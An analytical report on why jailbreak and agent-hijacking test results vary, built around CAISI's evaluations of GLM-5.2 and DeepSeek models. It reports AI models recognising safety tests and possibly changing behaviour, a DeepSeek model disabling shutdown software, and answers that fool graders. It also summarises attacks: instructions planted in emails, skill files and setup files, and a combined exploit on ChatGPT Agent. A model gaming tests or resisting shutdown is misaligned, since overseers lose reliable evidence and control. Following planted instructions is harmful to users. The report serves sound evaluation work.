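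Open weights also help hijackers, who can download the same model and practise on it privately. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 could therefore be too high or too low for a particular organisation. An agency thinking of using GLM-5.2 to sort its email needs the hijacking rate with its own protections in place, while an official worried about criminals needs to know what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals.

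### System prompts and input formats

The system prompt can change the result even when the model and safeguards stay the same. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked seven small open-weight models with three kinds of jailbreak. They prepared each attack against the model's default configuration, then reused it unchanged with five system prompts, each describing a personality trait. None of these prompts was about safety, and without a jailbreak the models never complied with a harmful request under any of them.

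The prompt sometimes made a large difference to how often jailbreaks succeeded. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 2% of the time in the default configuration and 58% of the time when the prompt described a conscientious character. The same prompt added only four percentage points with a second attack and nothing with the third. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the prompts lowered the success rate from 54% to 2%. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared. The default rate was 14%, and the rates with the role prompts ranged from 4% to 64%.

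In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personality prompts produced a higher rate than the default. The expected number would be about 17 or 18 if all six configurations were equally risky, because one of the five prompts would have the highest rate about five times in six. The count suggests that the default is neither a worst case nor a best case. The models are small and old, and current ones may be much less sensitive to these prompts.

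CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with the system prompt that Z.ai recommends. This is a reasonable choice, but businesses that build on a model usually write their own prompts. The same applies to US models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports child-safety problems that the company largely dealt with by changing the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai. A business that uses a different prompt wouldn't necessarily get that protection.

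When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so even a small change in wording can matter. CAISI doesn't say whether it also used the prompt for the other models. It probably didn't, because its scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are the same, to the nearest percentage point, as those it published in May.

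If so, the prompt affected the ranking. GLM-5.2 scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of the three mathematics benchmarks, by about two percentage points or less, but without the prompt it would have scored lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro on all three. Using each developer's recommended prompt is defensible because it shows what each model can do, but it means the models were not tested under quite the same conditions.

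The format in which an agent receives outside text also affects test results. Many developers use a template to insert an email or web page into the model's input. Some templates replace special characters, such as angle brackets, with codes, which makes it harder for the inserted text to imitate a trusted instruction. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) measured hijacking rates with and without this replacement. With it, the rate fell from 68% to 54% for GPT-4o mini and from 96% to 94% for GPT-4.1 mini, and stayed at 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap between the two OpenAI models was therefore 28 points without the replacement and 40 points with it.

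### The scaffold and the token budget

CAISI ran its agent tests with the ReAct agent from Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. In ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", the model reasons about the task between tool requests. CAISI wrote in its DeepSeek V4 evaluation that it controlled scaffolds and token budgets (limits on the word fragments a model reads and writes) across all benchmarks to make the results comparable.

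The budget limits how long an agent can work. CAISI counts *weighted tokens*:

output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Unique input counts each piece of text once, while total input counts it again each time the scaffold sends the growing conversation back to the model. The budget was one million weighted tokens on two benchmarks and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. A model that writes 20,000 tokens per step would use up the larger budget in fewer than 50 steps, while one that writes 2,000 could take more than a hundred if the tools returned only short results. An equal budget therefore gives some models fewer steps than others, and it can penalise a model that reasons at length.

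CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. A scaffold may suit one model better than another, which would lower their scores by different amounts and distort the comparison between them.

A tight limit can make an agent look safer than it is in a security test, because an agent that stops before it opens a poisoned email can't be hijacked by it. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, an open-weight model listed as OSS-120B had a lower hijacking rate than OpenAI's GPT models despite weaker safety training. The study attributes this to the model's limited context (the amount of text it can take in at once), which made it miss some planted instructions. Anthropic avoided this problem in its Opus 4.8 browser test by counting only attacks that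 the model had seen. CAISI doesn't give a token budget for HijackEval or report how often each model reached the planted text.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the tools the agent uses. VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, another of CAISI's reference models. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, but when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. HijackEval simulates only office work, so its results may not apply to agents that browse the web or control a screen.

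Scaffolds can differ widely in how much they change a model's average safety score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models directly and in three scaffolds, with about 60,000 scored answers. ReAct lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a task among several calls to the model and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, mainly because it removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on.

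The averages hid large differences between models. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras also measured bias, truthfulness and excessive refusal, but not jailbreaks or hijacking, so the small effect of ReAct may not apply to CAISI's security tests.

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested hijacking attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three scaffolds, including OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works with many companies' models. The attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. The benchmark has only 120 cases, so chance could explain much of this difference. The choice of model mattered more, with success rates from 40% to 75% across five models in OpenClaw. But the scaffold affected which attacks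 worked best. In OpenClaw, instructions hidden in the agent's own skill files were more effective than those in emails, and in Nanobot the order was reversed.

### One common scaffold or each developer's own

CAISI ran every model in the same scaffold, so differences between scaffolds can't cause the gaps between models. But many customers don't use models this way. A company that buys Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets Anthropic's system prompt, tools and checks along with the model. A comparison of products would run each model in the software its developer recommends.

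*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tested hijacking in legal work and found that the choice of agent software, or scaffold, made almost no difference. It ran models both in OpenClaw and in their own developers' agent kits. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) found that the scaffold mattered a great deal when malicious instructions were planted in the file of standing notes that an agent reads. It used 30 cases for each scaffold.

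| Study | Model | OpenClaw | Developer's own software |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | Opus 4.6 | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.7% | 13.3% |

In the first study, the Claude model was far more secure than the GPT models in either kind of software. In the second, Sonnet 4.5 looked less secure than GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, where the same kind of attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 60.0% of the time. The success rate against Sonnet fell to 13.3% in Claude Code, but under attack the agent also completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 83.3% in OpenClaw. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the agent doing less overall.

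*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports a tighter experiment that kept the model and files identical and changed only the agent software. The attack was hidden in a software project's setup instructions. An Opus model detected it in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in 9 of 30 runs in Copilot CLI, another coding agent. The study attributes the difference to a checkpoint in Claude Code that lets the model act on its suspicions before it runs a command. But on a variant of the attack, a Sonnet model detected the problem in every Copilot CLI run and in no Claude Code run. The study attributes this to Copilot's more security-minded system prompt.

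*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared the coding ability of four models in a simple common scaffold and in three fuller ones, including OpenAI's Codex CLI. None of the fuller scaffolds clearly improved any model's results, and in five of the twelve comparisons the results were clearly worse. This evidence gives little support to developers who may object that a common scaffold understates what their models can do.

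That study measured ability, and the security results are less reassuring. A common scaffold is better for comparing models, but it can miss protections that a product has, as it did with Sonnet 4.5. Testing each product in its own software captures those protections, but it measures the model and software together. CAISI tested hijacking in a single scaffold, so its results support claims about models in that scaffold but provide little evidence about whether Claude Code is safer than an agent that another company has built on GLM-5.2.

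## Whether the tested version is the one people use

A test measures one version of a model over a few days or weeks, even if the tester records the safeguards, system prompt and scaffold exactly. By the time officials cite the result, people may be using another version, and some may have been using a different one during the test.

### One name, several versions

The developer of a closed model can change the model or its filters without renaming the product. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which accompanied the change, distinguishes the two versions by month. A tester who writes only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could mean either version.

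The document also provides rare evidence of how much updates can matter, because OpenAI ran the same test on successive versions of ChatGPT's everyday model. The test uses difficult requests based on real conversations, with system-level safeguards turned off. The score is the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's policies.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | After the May update | After the June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
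|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 91.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Self-harm | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Hate | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

The share of unacceptable answers on gore fell from about 40% to 17% while the model was still called GPT-5.5 Instant. It rose to about 24% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a newer version isn't always safer. Resistance to attacks seems to have changed less. OpenAI judged the August models comparable to their recent predecessors on its jailbreak test, and every version it tested against known hijacking attacks resisted at least 99.8% of them.

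The test can also change. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave the model a score of 82.7% on hate at launch. The August document gives what appears to be the same version 100%, and the score of the older GPT-5.3 Instant also rose, from 90.4% to 100%. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. Comparing the 82.7% published in May with the 96.5% for the June update would suggest that the model had improved a great deal on hate, when its score fell slightly on a single version of the test.

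Filters can change even faster than models. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI commits to continuously attacking its own safeguards after release and fixing reported jailbreaks. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment identifies the US models by version number but doesn't give test dates, so readers can't match the results to a particular version of the filters.

A copy of DeepSeek's R1-0528 downloaded in 2025 has the same parameters today, so its tendency to refuse requests hasn't changed. If a report compared that copy with a closed US model, the DeepSeek figure is still accurate for the copy, but the US figure may now be too high or too low because the company can change its model. The DeepSeek figure may also be out of date for people who use DeepSeek's own app, since DeepSeek decides which model answers them, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT users.

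### Hosts and compressed copies

Two people who run the same open-weight model may be using different versions of it. Many operators use *quantization*, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. For example, the full version of GLM-5.2 uses 16 bits per parameter, while the FP8 version uses eight. Quantization rounds the parameters, which slightly changes the model's calculations and can change some of its answers.

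CAISI tested the FP8 version because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its own users, based on a listing on the marketplace OpenRouter. This was a sensible choice, but the tested configuration combined the compression of Z.ai's service with the absence of added filters, as in a privately run copy. A private operator might run the 16-bit version, or one compressed further than FP8.

To check its setup, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. This would catch a badly wrong setting or a copy seriously damaged by compression, but it doesn't verify the safeguards, because a model could refuse less often without getting more of these questions wrong. Small losses of ability could also go unnoticed. GLM-5.2's GPQA-Diamond score of 91.4% had a standard error of 2.0 points, so a drop of two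 or three points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

CAISI couldn't run the same kind of check on safeguards because Z.ai hadn't published any safeguard or hijacking scores to reproduce. This is a common problem with Chinese models, given how few of the releases in China Economic Review's account had a published safety result. CAISI could still have tested whether compression mattered by comparing the 8-bit and 16-bit versions on its 30 cyber requests and its hijacking scenarios.

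Customers of other hosting companies have a harder problem because they can't inspect the model copy they are using. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined ways to detect a host that secretly substitutes another model. One method is to run standard benchmarks through the host's interface and compare the scores with known results. This works poorly for detecting compressed copies, which score nearly as well as the original. Gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google model, scored 28.8% on GPQA-Diamond with an uncertainty of 4.7 points, so a drop of a point or two would go undetected. If the host doesn't disclose its temperature setting, that setting could also explain a lower score.

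*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a more sensitive check. The auditor runs the genuine weights to collect several responses to a prompt, gets one response from the host, and ranks them all with a scoring rule. If the host is running the same model, its response is equally likely to take any position in the ranking. If its responses take some positions too often over many prompts, the host is probably running something else. The study used the method to detect a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9b-it, including cases where the host sent only some of its traffic to the copy. The paper also warns that a dishonest host could spot unusual audit queries and answer those with the genuine model.

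This method requires the genuine weights, so an auditor could use it for GLM-5.2 but not for GPT-5.5. It also shows only that a host's copy differs from the original, not whether the copy is easier to jailbreak.

There is little direct evidence on how hosting affects safety. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 can't isolate the effect of the host because the two services he compared also had different filters and reasoning settings. The official weights he tested were already in a 4-bit format, so heavy compression is sometimes the developer's own choice.

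### Flaws that developers fix before publication

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but then found a way to combine them with a hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

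From May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its software, policy enforcement and classifier training. OpenAI does not say how long it took to fix these flaws.

Both institutes also attacked the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks of Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses the institutes found before and after release. The company patched some of them, and one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic doesn't give repair times either.

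The institutes' own accounts are much shorter. CAISI's statement of 25 September (CAISI, 2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The only published repair time, one business day, therefore comes from the company that made the repair.

CAISI published its comparison of DeepSeek's models with US models five days after its statement. Government testers had already helped improve the safeguards of two of the four US reference models, GPT-5 and Opus 4. The public learned about ChatGPT Agent's flaws after OpenAI had fixed them. CAISI has announced no similar arrangement with DeepSeek, and even if DeepSeek fixed a flaw, the fix could reach only people who downloaded new weights.

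Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. A model that has been through months of expert attacks and repairs may be safer, which matters to a buyer. But the result would also reflect the developer's access to government testers, not only its own work. The comparison would be misleading if CAISI scored the models with attacks it had already shown to OpenAI and Anthropic, since those companies could have prepared for them, but there is no sign that it did so. Most of the published collaboration concerned biological misuse and classifiers, while the 2025 comparison used a common jailbreak and requests about subjects such as phishing and malware, so their advantage on that test may have been small.

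Published weaknesses may also already be fixed when people read about them, but a developer's claim to have fixed one needs checking. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI developed a jailbreak in six hours, but a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied prevented UK AISI from verifying the final setup. UK AISI therefore has no figure for how long it would take to jailbreak the safeguards that OpenAI released.

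Even a verified fix may cover only the reported attack. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol and tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and further changes reduced that to zero. That result covers only this one attack, and UK AISI kept finding others.

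### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In June 2026, Neo Research, an independent lab in Singapore, measured it in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The lab used a test from Anthropic that puts a model in fictional scenarios where something threatens its goals or continued operation (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

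Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 showed signs of recognising the test in 60% of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in nearly 80%, according to *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, AI Safety Speaker events' notice for a talk by Neo Research's founder, Clement Neo. The rate for Chinese models had been close to zero a few months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro's written reasoning included a remark that its scenario was probably fictional.

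These percentages measure how often the models recognise a test, not how much recognition changes their behaviour. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the models adjust their responses when they recognise a test, while Chow said only that they could. The scenarios were about misbehaviour by the model itself, so recognition may be more or less common in jailbreak and hijacking tests.

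If recognition does change behaviour, it can reverse a ranking. Suppose attacks succeed at a rate *a* when a model takes the situation as real and at a rate *b* when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *r* of the tests. The measured attack success rate is then

(1 − r)a + rb.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that no attack succeeds once a model recognises the test, so *b* is zero. A model with a true rate of 30% that recognises 80% of the tests would score 6%. A model with a true rate of 10% that recognises 17% of them would score 8.3%. The first model would look safer even though attackers would succeed against it three times as often in real use. If both models recognised the same share of tests, their scores would be too low by the same factor and the ranking would be correct.

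A test can also make a model look less secure than it is. OpenAI notes that a model may behave carelessly because it takes the test for a toy environment where nothing matters. A model that detected that CAISI's office was simulated might therefore follow a malicious instruction that it would ignore in a real office.

OpenAI uses another model to flag places in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning where Sol considers how someone will grade or monitor it. The company suggests that tests where this happens can be treated much like tests whose questions the model saw in training. GPT-5.6 Sol considered grading or monitoring more often than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, but hardly ever when continuing real conversations from past users, so realistic material seems to reduce the problem. The method misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down, and outside testers often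 can't see a closed model's full reasoning.

US models don't always recognise tests more often than Chinese ones. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* measured how often models mentioned the grader, the reference solution or the test's design while working on biology benchmarks. Kimi K3 did so in about 61% of runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. The models and tasks were different from Neo Research's, so a single correction for all US or all Chinese models wouldn't work.

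UK AISI has cited growing evaluation awareness as a reason to interpret its own sabotage tests cautiously. CAISI does not report how often models recognised its GLM-5.2 security tests as tests, although a model might well notice that the office in HijackEval is simulated. The comparison also included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4. If their recognition rates differed as much on HijackEval as they did on Neo Research's scenarios, even the ranking among Chinese models could be wrong.

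### The DeepSeek comparison a year later

Some of the models in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation were already out of date when it appeared on 30 September 2025. R1-0528 had replaced the original R1, and Anthropic's post of 12 September had already mentioned Opus 4.1, the successor to Opus 4. DeepSeek had released V3.2-Exp, an experimental successor to V3.1, the day before the evaluation appeared. GPT-5 was still current, but by 12 December CAISI was calling GPT-5 and Opus 4 "older models" in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

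In the autumn of 2026, the result still applied to R1-0528 itself. An organisation that had kept a copy of those weights and added no protection could expect the same jailbreak to work on about 94% of similar requests. Its real risk may have grown, because attackers had another year to practise on the same weights.

The 8% average for US models was much less useful by then. Many customers had since replaced those models, and outsiders may not be able to repeat the tests on the closed ones with their original filters. They can repeat them on gpt-oss because its weights are public. The hijacking ratio of 12 had also become less useful, because it depends on the US models of 2025.

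The result was also poor evidence about DeepSeek's current products. In October 2026 a Chinese AI safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Those tests are a reason not to apply the 94% figure to the newer model, though they don't provide a new figure to replace it.

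The 2025 evaluation is still good evidence that DeepSeek's models in mid-2025 resisted a common jailbreak far less well than the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison. An official could reasonably use it to decide whether to remove old copies of R1-0528 from government computers, but would need a new test of DeepSeek's current service to decide whether to buy it.

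## Who or what decides that an attack succeeded

Testers who attack the right version of each model with equal effort still have to decide which attacks worked. The result depends on which grader they choose and what they count as a success.

### People, rules and models as graders

Human graders read and score each answer. Researchers use their scores as the standard for checking other graders, but people are slow and expensive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated graders by researchers in Munich and Montreal, collected 6,642 human labels on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and treated 3 or more as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people who had passed a short quiz to label the rest. When they rechecked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with the labellers 95% of the time on whether an answer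 was harmful.

Rule-based graders apply a fixed test, such as searching the model's answer for phrases like "I cannot help with that". They cost almost nothing to run and always score the same answer the same way, but they can count an unusually worded refusal as a successful attack.

Model graders are language models that read the request and the answer and judge whether the attack succeeded. They cope with varied wording and can grade hundreds of thousands of answers, so most large tests use them, including CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2. They also make odd mistakes. In Huang and colleagues' study of Llama 2, the trained classifier counted some responses as harmful even though they contained only technical markers and no words. The researchers had to filter these out.

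### How a grader's errors create a gap

Two rates describe a grader's errors. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes it catches, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose an attack truly succeeds with probability α, the target quantity. The grader can record a success in two ways. Either the attack succeeds and the grader notices, with probability TPR × α, or the attack fails and the grader counts it anyway, with probability FPR × (1 − α). The expected measured rate is the sum:

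TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. In 100 attacks on model A, it identifies 38 of the 50 real successes (a true positive rate of 0.76) and counts 8 of the 50 failures as successes (a false positive rate of 0.16), so the measured success rate is 46%. On model B, it identifies 45 real successes (0.90) and counts 15 failures as successes (0.30), so the measured rate is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader, although a check of its overall accuracy would have shown 80% for both models.

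In practice, some graders have misjudged one model more often than others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based grader and a GPT-4 grader both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful behavior. The graders rarely made this mistake with other models.

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

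This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for model A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for model B. The correction needs human labels for each model, because error rates from one model may not apply to another. The labels must also cover answers that the grader counted as failures, to show how many successes it missed. Even with 100 real successes and 100 real failures labelled for each model, uncertainty about the error rates would leave a margin of about plus or minus nine percentage points around the corrected 50%. If the grader is barely better than chance, TPR and FPR are nearly equal and the correction is useless.

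*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a correction that needs less human labeling. It multiplies the measured rate by the grader's *precision*, the share of its recorded successes that are real, so people need to label only the recorded successes. This removes the false successes but doesn't add back the real successes the grader missed. In the example, it would give 38% for model A and 45% for model B, which halves the false gap.

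Grader error is very unlikely to explain the gap between the attack success rates CAISI reported in 2025, which were 94% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 and 8% for the US models. If both true rates were 50%, the grader would have had to count at least 88% of the failed attacks on R1-0528 as successes and miss at least 84% of the successful attacks on the US models. The ratio between the two rates is much less certain, because failed attacks wrongly counted as successes may make up much of a measured rate close to zero. If the grader recognized 95% of successful attacks on every model and wrongly counted 5% of failed ones as successes, the true rates would be about 99% and 3%, and the ratio would be about 30 instead of 12.

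### Refusal, compliance, detail and accuracy

Error rates are meaningful only once the tester has defined a successful attack. The table shows how definitions can disagree by scoring five answers to a jailbreak that might come from the chatbot that must not reveal a novel's murderer.

| Answer | Did it respond? | Fully compliant? | Expected keywords? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | No | No | None | No answer to check |
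| Promises the name, then only summarises the plot | Yes | No | Some | No |
| Names the wrong person, with a motive and weapon | Yes | Yes | Some or most | No |
| Names the right person and nothing else | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes |
| Names the right person, with the motive and weapon | Yes | Yes | Most | Yes |

Four of the five answers count as successes if the grader requires only a response, but only two do if the answer must reveal the murderer. Either standard can be reasonable. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, because the study measured the model's willingness to comply. But an official worried about what an attacker could achieve needs to know whether the code runs.

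CAISI graded whether Z.ai's GLM-5.2 complied with requests and also counted keywords in its answers. The keyword count was valuable because the best jailbreak often made the answers less detailed. A jailbreak can make a model answer more requests but less usefully, and an attack success rate based on compliance would show only the first effect. By contrast, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbroken DeepSeek V4 Pro kept nearly all its usefulness in biology, chemistry and coding. The same compliance rate could therefore represent a greater danger from DeepSeek V4 Pro than from GLM-5.2.

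Counting keywords has its own weaknesses. A long, rambling answer can include the expected words by chance, and a correct answer can miss them by using different terms. Keywords also can't establish that an answer is right. CAISI's biology test didn't check accuracy, probably because that would take experts and a sensitive answer key. Some models give answers that only sound harmful, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Panfilov and colleagues, who found that these deceptive answers fool automated graders. A model that responds this way would look unsafe in CAISI's biology test even if its answers were useless to an attacker.

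CAISI's exploit tasks measured only how long a model kept working, so a model that spent 300 messages making no progress would score the same as one that built a working exploit. The capability results help separate compliance from ability. GLM-5.2 never refused, but on the full ExploitBench it achieved only 21.4% of the possible steps towards a working exploit, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 with its system-level safeguards switched off.

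### Partial and complete hijackings

Attacks on agents are often easier to grade, because the harm is usually an action that leaves a trace, such as the sent email that AgentDojo's program checks for. But such a program checks only what its designer specified, so one that inspects only outgoing mail will miss an agent that leaks the same information through a web form.

CAISI's HijackEval records whether an agent completed the malicious task partially or fully. In AgentDojo's ransom task, an agent that emails out the user's files and then stops has completed only one of three steps, but the attacker already has the files. A grader that counts only full completion would record this as a failed attack. That rule also favours less capable agents, which may follow the malicious instructions but make a mistake before they finish.

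CAISI's chart shows the share of scenarios in which an attack "successfully hijacked" each model, but the assessment doesn't specify whether partly completing the attacker's task counts. The omission matters most for GLM-5.2's rate of zero against public attacks. If only full completion counts, GLM-5.2 could have carried out part of an attacker's task in some scenarios and still scored zero.

### Whose rules define harm

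Even a perfect grader produces a misleading success rate if the requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests, some of them innocuous, and compliance rates in categories such as adult content were 80% to 94% without a jailbreak. They concluded that jailbreaks succeeded most often on political requests, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading because few of those requests clearly broke the policy.

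Chu and colleagues drew their categories from the policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. A test that compares companies has to choose whose rules apply. If the grader holds each model to its own developer's policy, a company can improve its score by forbidding less. If every model has to follow one policy, a model can fail for doing something its developer deliberately allows, such as helping security researchers study malware. A common policy is better for comparing risks, but the tester needs to publish and defend it.

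The mix of subjects in the requests can also determine which model looks safer. Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using 7,826 harmful requests. The ten categories included medical, legal and financial advice as well as malware and child exploitation, and every request counted equally.

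Franco's later revision added a newer model, Fable 5.1. Across the two kinds of attack used on all three models, the success rate was 8.19% against Fable 5.1 and 5.76% against Opus 4.8. But Fable 5.1 had the lower rate on both cybersecurity (1.17% versus 9.24%) and child safety (5.02% versus 10.78%). An agency concerned mainly with cyberattacks would prefer Fable 5.1 despite its higher overall rate.

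### How often graders are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four specialised model graders on answers from four open-weight models, which the researchers had attacked in several ways. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the answer. When the researchers sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, one grader judged 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B correctly, compared with 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

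These figures exaggerate how often graders fail in ordinary use. The researchers asked people to label only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals, the easiest cases. The four graders are also weaker than the leading models of 2026. But the flagged answers are the ones that make up an attack success rate, and by the study's counts people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, about 22%. (The study prints the two percentages the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

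False alarms most inflate the success rates of attacks that make many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one success across 100 harmless answers. In one comparison in the study, an attack called Best-of-N, which can try thousands of variations of a request, had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards.

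Using several graders helps less than one might hope. On some requests, the four graders almost unanimously disagreed with the human labels. The researchers raised average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 requests that graders judged most accurately, but a test limited to those would leave out subtler harms.

Automated graders may be less reliable on answers from Chinese models. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-message jailbreaks, a GPT grader's agreement with people was especially low on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Two newer graders gave success rates that differed by about 30% on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. CAISI tested much larger models, so the size of the error may not carry over, but these results are a good reason to check graders separately on Chinese and US models.

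Better graders exist, but they are far from perfect. The research organisation RAND found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points when models graded open-ended answers. Its best grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, combined weighted verdicts from three leading models. Agreement with human annotators reached a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

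### Judging the same successes again

The number of confirmed successes in Franco's study depended on how flagged answers were rechecked. A fast model grader flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and a panel of models then judged those answers again. The June version used three judges, one of which had also scored answers during the tree-search attack, and accepted a majority vote. This panel confirmed 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5. The revision used five judges from five companies and required four to agree, which reduced the totals to 1,315 and 620. The table gives the share of flagged successes that the five judges confirmed.

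| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which explores many rewordings and drops the weak ones | 54.4% | 59.9% |
| Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 15.5% | 29.6% |
| One persuasive rewording | 55.2% | 54.1% |

With Fable 5.1 included, the judges confirmed 3,217 of 6,840 flagged answers, or 47%. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone, the published figures imply that the judges confirmed only about 37%.

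Relying on the first grader would also have widened the measured gap between the two models. On the repeated-rewriting attack, its verdicts imply success rates of roughly 49% for Opus 4.8 and 16% for Fable 5, a threefold gap. After the second judging, the rates were 7.7% and 4.7%, a ratio of about 1.6. The two models did not face exactly the same requests in that attack, so the gap is only a rough measure of their relative security.

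Changing the judges also affected the models unequally, reducing the confirmed total by 19% for Opus 4.8 and 12% for Fable 5. In the original panel, one judge had confirmed 99–100% of the answers it reviewed, so an answer needed only one more vote to count. The new judges also differed in strictness, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirming 20.0% of flagged answers and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirming 66.5%. Changing the number of votes required also changed which model did worst.

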